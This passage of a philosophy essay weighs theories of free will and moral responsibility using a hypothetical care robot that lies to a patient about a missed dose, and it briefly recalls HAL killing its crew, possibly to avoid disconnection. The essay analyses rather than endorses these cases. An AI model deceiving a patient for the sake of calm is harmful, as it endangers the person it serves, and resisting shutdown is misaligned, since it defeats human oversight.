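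The main objection concerns how Black knows when to act. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to decide one way and never when he is about to decide the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and others replied with a dilemma. If the sign guarantees the decision, something earlier has fixed what Jones will decide, and a libertarian will not agree that he is responsible. If it does not guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide otherwise after the sign appears, so he has an alternative.

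Pereboom answered with the case of Joe, in which the device doesn't need a sign of the decision Joe actually makes. Joe is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might go ahead. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make Joe choose to cheat if it detected one. None occurs to him, he cheats, and the device stays idle. Joe could not have chosen honesty, but nothing before his choice guaranteed that he would cheat. A defender of the principle can still say that Joe could have thought of a moral reason, but it is strange for his guilt to depend on that, since the thought would only have set off the device.

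Pereboom's reply does not help with the care robot, because the robot's software is deterministic, so a libertarian would excuse it with or without a standby program. The philosopher John Martin Fischer's reply fits the robot better. He is willing to suppose that Jones is not responsible if an earlier cause fixed his decision. But he argues that Black's idle device cannot be the reason Jones is excused, since it had no effect on him. He concludes that a lack of alternatives does not by itself excuse anyone.

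This result is more modest than Frankfurt wanted, and it does not show that determinism is compatible with responsibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Black only *would* have intervened, while in a deterministic world the past actually produces the decision. Compatibilists who think responsibility does not require alternatives therefore have to say which ways of producing a decision leave the agent responsible. In 1969 Frankfurt proposed that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Someone who also did it because he really wanted to may be responsible, even if determinism is true. For the care robot, it is difficult to say what "really wanted" would mean.

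### Wanting to have the will one has

Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* distinguishes first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Pomona College's course notes on the article recount its example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving, so as to understand his patients, but does not want the craving to move him to take the drug. If he did want it to move him, he would have a second-order volition. Frankfurt thinks that only beings with such volitions are persons.

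A being with desires but no second-order volitions is a "wanton". Animals and very young children are wantons. A wanton can also reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act. The care robot, as described so far, is at best a rational wanton. It can predict how the patient will react to each reply, but it has no preference about whether honesty or calm should decide which reply it gives.

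Frankfurt compares three drug addicts with irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain but never does. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt says the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

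Engineers could build robots that resemble the unwilling and willing addicts by adding a program that reviews which considerations determined each reply and ranks them. In one robot, the program ranks honesty first but cannot change the scoring rule, so the robot keeps lying and recording that honesty should have taken priority. In the other, the program ranks calm first and would restore the old scoring rule if someone changed it. On Frankfurt's account, the second robot is the better candidate for blame.

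It is harder to say whether the machine's rankings are second-order volitions. Frankfurt says that second-order volitions are simply preferences, which need not be moral and which a person may form capriciously. By that standard, if the scoring rule expresses desires at all, a preference about which part of it should prevail seems to qualify. But Frankfurt also says that a person *cares* about his will, and using one number to rank others may not amount to caring.

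Gary Watson raised a related problem in 1975. A second-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what the person really wants better than other desires do. Watson instead distinguished what people value from what they merely desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing so. We could likewise ask why the robot's review program, rather than its scoring rule, represents what the robot really wants.

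Frankfurt answers that a person can commit himself so decisively to a desire that no question about higher-order desires remains open. In later articles, as Scanlon notes, he describes this as identifying wholeheartedly with a desire. But in software, there might be no further question only because the engineers stopped at two levels of desire. Frankfurt's account therefore either requires very little of a machine or depends on a kind of caring that it does not explain.

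Frankfurt sees no incoherence in one person being responsible for another's having a free will. If someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both may be *fully* responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is *solely* responsible. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. So blaming the robot would not have to reduce the company's responsibility.

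### Fischer and Ravizza's test

Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), look at how an action's source responds to reasons. In one example, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers right, and the instructor lets her, but he would have turned the car right anyway if she had tried to go elsewhere. Sally lacks what they call regulative control, because she cannot make the car go anywhere else, but she still has guidance control, because she is the one steering it. They think responsibility requires only guidance control, and their account of it has four parts.

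1. **Hold fixed the mechanism that produced the action.** For Jones, this is his ordinary deliberation, without interference from Black. We then ask how that mechanism would behave in other situations.
2. **Look for regular recognition of reasons.** In a range of situations where there is sufficient reason to act differently, an agent using this mechanism must recognise the reason. The pattern has to be intelligible, and some of the reasons have to be moral ones.
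3. **Look for at least one reaction.** In at least one possible situation, the agent must recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act differently for that reason.
4. **Check that the mechanism is the agent's own.** The agent must have taken responsibility for it, by coming to see itself as the source of its actions and as a fair target of praise and blame. This view of itself has to rest on suitable evidence.

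Delarivière's *Artificial Free Will* illustrates an intelligible pattern with the example of Matilda, who is dancing. She might reasonably refuse to stop for €100. But if she would stop for exactly €92.35 and for no other sum, nobody could make sense of her as weighing money against dancing.

The second part of the test requires a regular pattern, while the third requires only a single case. Fischer and Ravizza defend this difference by arguing that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any. We still blame weak-willed people, who regularly see what they ought to do but don't do it.

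Alfred Mele's example of an agoraphobic man shows why reacting to one sufficient reason may not be enough for responsibility. Fred is so afraid of leaving his house that he has stayed indoors for years. He sees that he has excellent reason to attend his daughter's wedding next door, but he cannot make himself go. He would run out if the house caught fire. His mechanism therefore reacts to at least one sufficient reason, yet it seems wrong to blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could say that a different mechanism, such as panic, takes over in a fire. But they have no general rule for telling mechanisms apart, so they risk drawing the distinction to fit the answer they already want. The example seems to show that reacting to an extreme reason is poor evidence of an ability to react to ordinary ones.

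### Twenty situations for the care robot

Suppose engineers test the robot in 20 simulated situations (the figures here are invented). In each one it has missed a dose and has sufficient reason to admit it, but the drug, the patient's mood and the people in the room vary. Its records show that in 18 situations it counted the risk to the patient as a reason to tell the truth. It acted on that reason in 3 of them and lied in the other 15. In the remaining 2 situations, it did not recognise the reason.

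| Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism throughout | Same software in every run | Passes if the whole program is the mechanism |
| Regular, intelligible recognition of reasons | 18 of 20 | Passes if the 2 failures make sense |
| Some of the reasons are moral | Risk to the patient appears in the records | Undecided |
| At least one reaction | 3 of 20 | Passes |
| Ownership | Not tested | Undecided |

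The two failures would make sense if both involved a new drug that the robot had no information about. They would be much more worrying if the robot overlooked the risk whenever a patient's surname began with M. In either case, the robot recognises reasons far more often than it acts on them, like a weak-willed person.

Fischer and Ravizza require only one reaction, so the robot's three are enough to meet the third requirement. A trial like this can't show that the robot fails the requirement, because even if it had scored zero, it might have told the truth in a twenty-first situation. To show that it fails, the engineers would have to read the code and find, for example, a penalty so large that the robot could never choose an honest reply.

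It also matters in which 3 situations the robot told the truth. If the patient was minutes from death in all of them, the robot may be like Fred, who would leave only if the house caught fire. If a nurse was listening in all of them, the robot may have been responding to the chance that she would find out, rather than to the risk to the patient. The engineers could check by rerunning those situations without the nurse.

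Requiring a higher rate, as Mele's objection might suggest, would not settle whether the robot can be honest. If it had to act on the reason in perhaps half of the situations in which it recognises it, the robot would fail, because it does so in only one in six. But an agent with a low rate may be unable to be honest, or may be able to be honest but usually isn't. A nurse who admitted only one mistake in six would not seem less blameworthy because the rate was low.

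The choice of mechanism could change the result more than any of this. Suppose a language model in the robot detects the danger to the patient, but a separate scoring rule gives that danger almost no weight. The whole program recognises reasons in 18 situations, but the scoring rule may not recognise any. Delarivière proposes a practical test, which is to judge two parts separately if we can separate them and there is some point in doing so, as with a tumour that interferes with a person's thinking. This works fairly well for brains, which are hard to take apart. But engineers can replace almost any part of a program, so under this test the scoring rule might count, like the tumour, as something that happened to the robot rather than as part of the robot.

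Ownership remains undecided for a different reason. Engineers could easily make the robot say that it accepts blame, but Fischer and Ravizza require that evidence lead it to see itself as open to blame. The robot might learn from the nurses' complaints that its replies affect patients and that people blame it for them. Whether a view of itself that its makers installed could also count is part of a wider dispute about designed agents.

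### HAL and higher-order beliefs

Dennett's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020, first published in 1997) applies a similar idea to HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and murders most of its crew. Dennett starts from the legal idea of *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, which involves purposes, beliefs or negligence but not feelings. A murderer is no less guilty for being cold-blooded, and Dennett thinks *Star Trek*'s unemotional Spock could be guilty too.

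Dennett thinks that the chess computer Deep Blue already had simple beliefs and purposes when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. He gives Deep Blue the credit for winning because its designers did not find the winning moves, just as Kasparov's teachers and parents did not find his. But he does not think Deep Blue was fully morally responsible, because it could not notice and criticise the settings that guided its search or discuss the themes in its play. A responsible machine would need to be a "higher-order intentional system", with beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. HAL seems to have these. When HAL remarks that he has never seen anything quite like a certain fault before, he shows that he notices the fault is new as well as reacting to it.

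Dennett's requirement resembles Frankfurt's, but his argument for it is more practical. He argues that a machine working in the wider world would have to divide its attention among many projects and watch for dead ends and bad habits in its own thinking. This is a good reason to expect capable machines to monitor themselves, but it less clearly shows that self-monitoring makes them responsible. Dennett presents self-monitoring only as a necessary condition for responsibility.

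Dennett's discussion of excuses brings him closer to Fischer and Ravizza. HAL's possible excuses are that he went insane, acted in self-defence because the crew meant to disconnect him, or underwent something like brainwashing. Dennett suggests that training differs from brainwashing if the agent can still think for itself, meaning that new evidence and rational persuasion can still move it. On this view, the 15 lies the care robot told despite a good reason not to could count in its favour. If nothing anyone said could have made it more honest in those situations, its capacity was diminished and it had a partial excuse.

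### Whether an explanation could change the robot

Delarivière bases a compatibilist account of artificial free will on this openness to persuasion. The account is utilitarian and treats holding someone responsible as one way of preventing harm, alongside isolation, punishment and destruction. Holding someone responsible is usually the least burdensome of these, because explaining why an action was wrong can change what someone does without any force. An agent has free will to the extent that this "responsibility strategy" could work on it.

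An engineer who changes a number in the care robot to stop it lying prevents harm, but this is not the responsibility strategy, because the robot didn't have to understand anything. Suppose instead that a nurse explains to it why a heart patient needs to know about a missed dose. If the robot then also becomes more honest about missed insulin and unreported falls, the explanation has affected it much as it would a new member of staff. Delarivière thinks this kind of response requires recursive self-control, in which the machine predicts and evaluates its own behaviour, including its predictions, and the results affect the rest of the system.

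Delarivière warns against kludges, which are programming shortcuts that make a machine seem more complex than it is. A company vice president once mistook ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, for an employee who was dodging his questions. A ready-made apology for missed doses would be a kludge. Delarivière expects kludges to be detectable because they cannot respond flexibly to new reasons, so engineers can look for that inflexibility.

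This account is weak because it ties responsibility to whether blame would do any good. Pereboom, who rejects basic desert, could still agree that explanations improve some machines. The patient's family may want to know whether the robot deserves blame for what it did, and telling them that it may behave better in future would not answer that question. Delarivière's conditions describe a kind of control that matters for teaching and correcting a machine. Deciding whether that control is enough for desert requires a further argument, for humans as well as machines.

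### Responding to reasons or deferring to people

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that moral agents need intentions, an adequate capacity to respond to moral reasons, and autonomy. Gudmunsen thinks many machines already have intentions, because intentions are states that play a certain role in guiding behaviour. Philosophers commonly ascribe intentions to companies and other groups on the same grounds.

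Gudmunsen does not include consciousness among the requirements for moral agency. Gudmunsen argues that people are good at telling which beings are moral agents without knowing which are conscious. One objection is that we know other humans are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans. Another is that a requirement can be real even if it is hard to check. People could recognise gold long before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, but its atomic number is still what makes it gold. The restriction deals with the first objection better than the second. The argument gives us some reason not to assume that consciousness is necessary, but it does not show that consciousness is unnecessary.

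Gudmunsen also thinks a machine could respond to moral reasons and still not be responsible, because it relies on moral deference, which means taking someone else's word for what is right. A man who never lies to patients because his sister told him not to may behave perfectly without understanding why lying is wrong. The care robot might likewise count the risk to the patient as a reason only because the people who prepared its training examples had marked such replies as wrong. Its 18 successes would then be evidence of their moral judgement more than its own. Gudmunsen concludes that artificial agents normally fail to be both responsive to moral reasons and autonomous, and suggests that evolving them would be more promising than designing them in the usual way.

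However, the nurse also learned from other people that lying to patients is wrong. The judgement may be her own because she can turn it against those who taught her, for example by telling her manager that the ward's habit of reassuring everyone is dishonest. Engineers could test the robot for a similar ability by telling it that false reassurance is acceptable on this ward and repeating the 20 situations. If it no longer counted the risk to the patient as a reason in any of them, it had probably been deferring all along. If it still counted that risk in most of them, it would not be deferring to the ward, but it might still be deferring to the people who prepared its training examples.

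## Freedom in the categorical sense, and whether a machine could have it

A deterministic robot could in principle recognise moral reasons, act on them and even resist bad advice. Incompatibilists would still not blame it for a lie it told, because the past and the laws of nature left it no alternative. They need to argue that blame requires alternatives, since Frankfurt's cases suggest that it does not.

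Peter van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, starts from what it means for something to be a person's fault. A man promises to feed a friend's cat but stays at home, and the cat starves. If the death is his fault, he failed to do something he should have done. So if he had asked himself beforehand whether he ought to feed the cat or stay at home, the right answer would have been to feed it. But that answer is right only if he was able to feed it. Van Inwagen concludes that people are responsible for what they did only if they were able, on some occasion, to act otherwise. By the same reasoning, the patient's illness is the robot's fault only if the robot was at some point able to act otherwise.

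The argument is persuasive about advice, since it is pointless to tell people to do what they cannot do. It is less persuasive about Frankfurt's Jones, because few people would excuse him on learning of a device that never switched on. It also leaves open what "able" means, so a compatibilist could accept the conclusion and read "able" in one of the conditional ways.

Van Inwagen treats it as a conclusion of incompatibilism that an agent who could have acted otherwise could have done so in exactly the same circumstances. He complains that Dennett mistakes this conclusion for a premise, and he blames the confusion on the ambiguity of "could have". A politician might tell a careless colleague, "You could have ended my career", meaning that it nearly happened. The same words to a rival who kept a secret mean that the rival had the power to end it. Van Inwagen's claim about blame concerns this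 power, so he needs a separate argument to show that determinism takes it away.

### The consequence argument

If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together settle everything anyone does. Nobody has a choice about either, so nobody would have a choice about what they do. Van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) sets out this argument formally, and Gustafsson's *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* (2017) gives the standard version.

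In the formal version, N*p* means "*p* is true, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". The sign □ means "it is logically necessary that", and ⊃ means "if … then". There are two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*.
- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* ⊃ *q*), infer N*q*.

Alpha is the rule that no one has a choice about logical truths. Beta is the rule that if no one has a choice about one fact, or about whether a second fact follows from it, then no one has a choice about the second. For example, if no one has a choice about whether a storm will cut the power, or about whether the lift will stop if the power goes, then no one has a choice about whether the lift will stop.

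Let *P₀* describe the whole world at a moment before anyone existed to make choices, let *L* be the laws of nature, and let *P* be the fact that the care robot told the patient she had taken her tablet.

1. □((*P₀* & *L*) ⊃ *P*). This follows from determinism.
2. □(*P₀* ⊃ (*L* ⊃ *P*)). This restates line 1.
3. N(*P₀* ⊃ (*L* ⊃ *P*)). This follows from line 2 by Alpha.
4. N*P₀*. This is a premise: no one has any choice about the distant past.
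5. N(*L* ⊃ *P*). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. N*L*. This is a premise: no one has any choice about the laws.
7. N*P*. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

So no one ever had a choice about whether the robot would lie, including the robot and the engineers who wrote its scoring rule.

### The coin that nobody tossed

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a fault in Beta. They noticed that Alpha and Beta together imply a further rule, agglomeration, which lets us infer N(*p* & *q*) from N*p* and N*q*. Hausmann (2025) sets out the steps in *How to Make Beta Better*. It is logically necessary that if *p* is true, then if *q* is true, both are. No one has a choice about that, by Alpha, and applying Beta twice then gives N(*p* & *q*).

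Suppose a woman has a coin and could toss it but doesn't. Let *p* be "the coin does not fall heads" and *q* be "the coin does not fall tails". Both are true. She has no choice about *p*, because she cannot make the coin fall heads, and no choice about *q*, because she cannot make it fall tails. But she has a choice about whether both are true, since she could make one of them false by tossing the coin. Agglomeration therefore fails, and since Alpha looks undeniable, Beta must be invalid.

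Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of his operator. On the new reading, a truth is "untouchable" if no one has ever been able to act in such a way that it *might* have been false. The coin might have fallen heads if the woman had tossed it, so *p* is not untouchable and the counterexample no longer works. Hausmann argues that the revised Beta follows from the standard logic of conditionals, although van Inwagen is less confident of it than he once was of the original. The counterexample may not have refuted even the original rule. Merlussi (2022), in *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)*, points out that it works only if we deny that an untossed coin either would or would not have fallen heads if tossed, and some theories of conditionals accept that one or the other must be true.

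A shorter version, based on a rule of David Widerker's, does not need the original Beta. It treats the past and the laws as one truth, *P₀* & *L*. If that truth would still have held whatever anyone did, and it logically guarantees the lie, then the robot would still have lied whatever anyone did. So the consequence argument can be made valid, and the dispute is over its premises.

The repair makes those premises harder to defend, because the claim that no one could act so that the laws *might* be false is stronger than the claim that no one could act so that they *would* be false. Followers of David Hume think the laws of nature only summarise what happens. On that view, the laws may not yet be settled while events are unfolding, so they might turn out differently whatever anyone does. Gustafsson shows that the argument remains valid if only one of the two premises takes the stronger form.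 An incompatibilist can therefore say that no one could act so that the past might have been different, but only that no one could act so that the laws would be false. A Humean will find this weaker claim about the laws much harder to reject than the stronger one.

### Lewis on breaking the laws

David Lewis rejected the premise about laws in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). Suppose determinism is true, and the nurse did not look at the patient's tablet tray but was able to. If she had looked, either the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis thought the distant past would have been the same and a tiny exception to the actual laws would have occurred shortly beforehand. Perhaps one of her nerve cells would have fired when it actually did not.

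Lewis distinguished two abilities to explain why this does not mean the nurse could work miracles. She was able to do something such that, *if she had done it*, a law would have been broken. An ability to do something that would *itself* have broken a law, or caused one to be broken, would be incredible, and she did not have it. Lewis thought that compatibilists need only the first ability, because the law would already have been broken by the time she looked at the tray.

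Gustafsson replies that Lewis keeps too little of the past fixed. The distant past seems to be out of our control because it is past, not because it is distant. If we also hold fixed everything up to the moment she acts, no exception to the laws of nature can occur before her act, so the act itself would have to break them. Her character and thinking would also have been the same, so they could not explain why she acted differently. In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) defends Carl Ginet's related idea that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past", though he does not expect to convert anyone who rejects it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of van Inwagen's collected papers, *Thinking about Free Will*, defends Lewis against him.

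A compatibilist can maintain their view without contradiction, but they must accept that people are able to do things they would have done only if the laws of nature or the recent past had been slightly different. Some philosophers find this absurd, while others think it is just what ability is in a deterministic world.

All of this applies equally to the nurse and the robot. If we replace the robot's lie in the seven lines with the nurse's failure to look at the tray, every step still works, because no step mentions neurons or software. Lewis's reply also applies to the robot, since a single charge in its memory could have been different a moment before it spoke. Anyone who wants to excuse the robot on these grounds and still blame the nurse must therefore also claim that people's choices are undetermined in a way that leaves them in control. The consequence argument provides no evidence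 for that claim.

### Being the source of an action

An undetermined action could still be an accident, like a twitch. Many incompatibilists therefore also want the action to begin with the agent.

Immanuel Kant rejected the idea that an action is free as long as its causes lie inside the agent. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he called this a "wretched subterfuge" and wrote that such merely comparative freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, a clockwork jack that turns a roast by itself once wound up. The care robot fits this description. Its sentence came from its own program and records, but people had supplied the program. Kant was concerned with people, though, and thought that they too would be turnspits if their choices were only links in a chain of events in time. He avoided this result by holding that people, as they are in themselves, stand outside that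 chain.

Roderick Chisholm kept the agent inside time but gave it a special way of causing things. In *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964) he used Aristotle's example of a man who moves his hand, which moves a staff, which moves a stone. At some point, Chisholm argued, the man himself brings about an event in his brain, and no earlier event causes him to do so. Philosophers call this agent causation. Chisholm admitted that he could say little about how a man's causing a brain event differs from the event's just happening, except that in one case the man caused it. But he thought ordinary causation between events was equally hard to explain.

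Robert Kane wanted agents to be the source of their actions without relying on any special kind of causation. His condition of ultimate responsibility, which van Inwagen quotes, is that an agent who is responsible for an action must also be at least partly responsible for any cause or motive that was enough to guarantee it. If a nurse lies because a settled habit guarantees it, she is responsible for the lie only if she is partly responsible for the habit. Earlier choices may have formed the habit, but if those choices also had sufficient causes, she must be partly responsible for those causes. The series can stop only at choices that nothing was sufficient to produce, which Kane calls self-forming. Not every free act has to be self-forming. Kane can agree that Luther could do no other and still hold him responsible, provided that earlier self-forming choices helped make him the kind of man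 who could do no other.

Van Inwagen, who is also an incompatibilist, thinks it is a mistake to add the condition that an agent be the source of its actions. In *Metaphysics* (2009), he describes free will as sometimes being able to take more than one fork in the road. He thinks that adding the source condition is like saying that locomotion requires something besides a change of place. However, he is objecting to how philosophers use the term "free will", and blame could still depend on where actions come from.

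Galen Strawson argues that no one could ever meet the demand to be an ultimate source. Applied to the nurse, his argument runs as follows:

1. She does what she does because of the way she is.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in the mental respects that matter.
3. To be ultimately responsible for that, she must have chosen to be that way, on the basis of values she already had.
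4. She must then be ultimately responsible for those values, and so on without end.

Nobody can complete an endless series of choices. Chance doesn't help, because a character that luck has altered is not the nurse's own work. The argument doesn't depend on whether determinism is true, and it applies to the robot as well as the nurse.

Kane would reject the third step. Suppose the nurse is torn between honesty and protecting herself, nothing determines in advance which she will choose, and she chooses honesty. She has made herself slightly more honest without first choosing to become so. Strawson would answer that if nothing about her settled the choice, she was lucky to choose well. Kane therefore has to show that an undetermined choice need not be luck. Robots are a useful test case because engineers can see where chance enters the process.

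### A deterministic program in an undetermined world

Suppose the world is not deterministic and people sometimes make undetermined choices, but the care robot's software is still deterministic. *P₀* and *L* then no longer guarantee the lie, because the patient might have decided not to ask about her tablet, or the company might have written a different scoring rule.

A narrower version of the argument still applies to the robot. As long as its hardware works properly, the program and stored data it started with, together with all its sensor readings since, guarantee the lie. The company chose the program, and most of the readings came from patients, nurses and the weather. The robot affected some readings itself, for instance by rolling closer to a bed, but its program and earlier readings had already determined that it would. It therefore never had a choice about anything that led to the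 lie.

If the patient had put the question differently, the robot might have told her the truth. In van Inwagen's terms, this shows only that things might have gone otherwise, not that the robot had the power to make them go otherwise. The robot has neither form of categorical freedom, even though it works in a world with an open future.

### Replaying the lie a thousand times

Engineers could give the robot's own choice more than one possible outcome by connecting it to a physical source of randomness, such as a quantum device. The random sampling in language models, by contrast, usually comes from a fixed formula. If the honest reply and the false one received exactly equal scores and the device broke the tie, the robot could say either one given exactly the same past and the same laws of nature.

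Van Inwagen argues against counting this as freedom in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, an essay on a teaching website, quotes the main passage. In his example, Alice has to choose between telling the truth and lying, and nothing determines which she will do. God then repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before her choice and lets it run again. After about a hundred replays she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and after about a thousand the figures are 493 and 508. Anyone watching would become convinced that the result of the next replay was a matter of chance.

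Engineers could come close to doing this with the robot. They could restore its memory to its exact state at three o'clock and play it the same recording of the patient's question, and repeat this 1,000 times. If each reply has a probability of one half, they should expect about 500 lies, and the total will nearly always be between 450 and 550. In every run the robot has the same record of the missed dose, the same forecast of her reaction and the same scores. The only relevant difference is the signal from the device, which the robot cannot influence. The device therefore makes a second reply possible without giving the robot any control over which reply it makes.

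In Alice's case nobody can point to a device, so a libertarian may want to say that Alice herself made the difference. But she was the same in every replay up to the moment she chose, so whether she lied or told the truth seems to be luck. This is the luck objection to libertarianism. Van Inwagen thinks agent causation does not remove the problem. In his example, a woman called Marie agent-causes a certain brain event in perhaps 30% of the replays, and it still looks like chance whether she will do so next time. Seth Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined actions they call free from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would call free, such as the result of the robot's tie-breaker.

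Van Inwagen thinks that people are sometimes to blame, that blame requires free will, and that determinism would rule free will out. He therefore calls free will a mystery rather than concluding that nobody has it.

However, the replay test may be unfair. Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of a very large number of replays: the proportion of each choice could settle at some figure between 0 and 1, every choice could be the same, or the proportion could keep changing without settling. The first looks like chance, the second like determinism, and the third like chance with unstable odds. None looks like a person in control, so we can't conclude from Alice's record that she lacked control. The case against control is stronger for the robot, because we know what broke the tie.

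*Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* criticizes van Inwagen for letting chance produce the action directly. Chance could come in earlier, by affecting which options the agent considers. The engineers could move the device to the stage where the robot's software proposes replies, and raise the score for honesty so that the honest reply ranks highest whenever the software proposes it. If the software proposes it in half the runs, the robot will again lie about 500 times. This is some improvement, because the robot now always picks the reply it ranks highest. But it still has no control over whether the honest reply is proposed, and it lies whenever it isn't.

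### Kane's reply

Kane accepts that the past doesn't determine a self-forming choice but denies that this makes the choice mere luck. In one of his examples, a man arguing with his wife swings his arm down on her favourite glass tabletop, trying to break it. An undetermined process in his nerves makes it uncertain whether the blow will be hard enough. If the glass breaks, he can't excuse himself by blaming chance, because he did what he was trying to do and the chance of failure was only an obstacle he overcame.

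On Kane's account, a self-forming choice involves two such efforts at once. Suppose a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She tries to make herself stop and help, but also to make herself go on to the meeting. Each effort interferes with the other, and the conflict produces indeterminism in her brain. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. If we replayed the scene 1,000 times and she stopped in 500 of the replays, she would have acted on purpose in all 1,000.

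Engineers could imitate this structure. One process in the robot would work towards telling the patient about the missed dose because of the risk to her heart, and another would work towards keeping her calm. Physical noise could make either process fail, and failure would be more likely the more closely the two were matched. When the calming process won, the false sentence would express an aim the robot had been pursuing and would no longer be the output of a tie-breaker. Kane's account does not require the two efforts to occur in living cells. If the account is right about the businesswoman, a machine could in principle meet the same conditions, as long as its two processes really are efforts and the machine has a stake in both.

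Kane's reply shows that chance is not always an excuse, but it is less convincing when a person makes two opposed efforts. The man with the tabletop had one aim, and the blow achieved it. The businesswoman was trying to do two incompatible things, so one effort was bound to fail, and nothing about her explains why that one failed instead of the other. Kane is right that she acted for a reason of her own either way. But we would usually blame her for going to the meeting *rather than* helping, and on his account she had no more control over which of the two she did than the robot has over its noise.

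### Søvik's robot that forms itself

In *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, Atle Ottesen Søvik (2022) offers a libertarian account of freedom and applies it directly to machines. He treats the mind as an ordinary causal process that is free only if some of its events are undetermined. People begin life without free will, and innate desires or chance settle their first choices. They experience the results as good or bad and store them as memories. These memories make up what the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio calls the autobiographical self, and they influence later choices, which lead to further memories. Søvik says that nothing can cause itself, but that a self can cause much of its own content over time. Freedom therefore comes in degrees, depending on how far this self shapes a choice and how independent it has become.

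Søvik thinks a robot could develop in the same way. Standard textbooks already describe machines that weigh goals against one another and learn from feedback, and researchers have built robots that adjust to people's facial expressions or store important experiences to guide later choices. Two identical care robots might start work on different wards. After a year of undetermined events, one might have learned from a patient's collapse that hiding a missed dose is dangerous, and the other from grateful families that people welcome reassurance. Søvik would blame the designers for what such a robot does at first, and increasingly the robot itself as it changes from within.

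Strawson would object that the robot's first choices came from its factory settings or from chance, and that everything later grew out of them. Søvik's idea that freedom comes in degrees makes the growth of a self easier to picture, but it does not show that many small influences, none of them ultimately the robot's own, can add up to an ultimate source. Søvik also says that machines can become free by acting on "indetermined experiences and learning", but a deterministic program could do that in an undetermined world and still have had no choice about its lie. To be able to act otherwise given the same past, the robot would need indeterminism in its choices as well as its experiences, which raises the question of luck again.

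Søvik also gives up basic desert. Following the philosopher Manuel Vargas, he treats blame much as Delarivière does, as a way of improving behaviour through the agent's own deliberation. But blame could improve a deterministic robot's behaviour too, so it is unclear why he needs indeterminism. He answers that blaming someone can affect which of several possible futures happens only if the world is undetermined. This may make the practice feel more important without making anyone more deserving of blame.

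He believes that human consciousness is not physical and that the robots he has in mind lack it. He thinks their freedom and responsibility would be real but non-conscious, without understanding in the full sense or any feeling of being blamed.

### Reasons for excluding every machine

Kantian philosophers have tried to show that machines cannot be free in the relevant sense, however engineers build them. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, begin from Kant's idea that a rational being acts on its *representation* of laws, whereas a thing merely behaves as laws describe. A moral agent must also be autonomous, bound only by laws it gives itself. They argue that a robot's moral rules ultimately come from what Kant called "an alien hand", whether engineers program them or the robot learns them from data.

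As with moral deference, the origin of a robot's morality cannot be the problem by itself, since the nurse also learned hers from other people. Benossi and Bernecker partly allow for this by also considering a weaker idea of autonomy, on which an agent need not be the author of the moral law but must make it binding on itself. They say that robots seem unable to do this, but they give little argument for the claim, which is the one that matters most. A robot that stayed honest when instructed not to, and could explain why, would at least appear to treat the rule as binding.

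Benossi and Bernecker add that a robot would also need certain feelings. Kant thought that God's will automatically agrees with the moral law, so God has no duties. Robots differ because their rules can conflict, as when a self-driving car has to weigh its passengers' comfort against someone's safety. A being whose will can conflict with the moral law needs something that makes it responsive to that law, and in people Kant assigns this role to moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself. This is a more specific reason to doubt that the care robot qualifies, since its scoring rule contains nothing like remorse. Whether something other than a feeling could play the same role remains open. Benossi and Bernecker sometimes call robot moral agency impossible and sometimes very unlikely, and their arguments better support the weaker claim.

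It is also difficult to use Kant's own view of freedom to exclude machines. Kant holds that no one can observe the freedom behind an action, and that people learn they are free only through their awareness of being morally bound. If so, finding only causes in the robot's circuits would not prove that it lacked freedom, because an inspection of the nurse's brain would also find only causes.

Other philosophers exclude machines because of the kind of thing an agent is. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued in *What Robots Can and Can't Be* (1992) that engineers will never build a person, because persons are not automata, and free will was among his grounds. An agent-causal version of this argument would be that a robot contains no single subject that could be the cause of its actions. Its processor, memory and motors each cause things, and "the robot" is only a name for the collection. Søvik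 takes seriously a similar objection, that a machine is "just bits and pieces" with no "I" among them.

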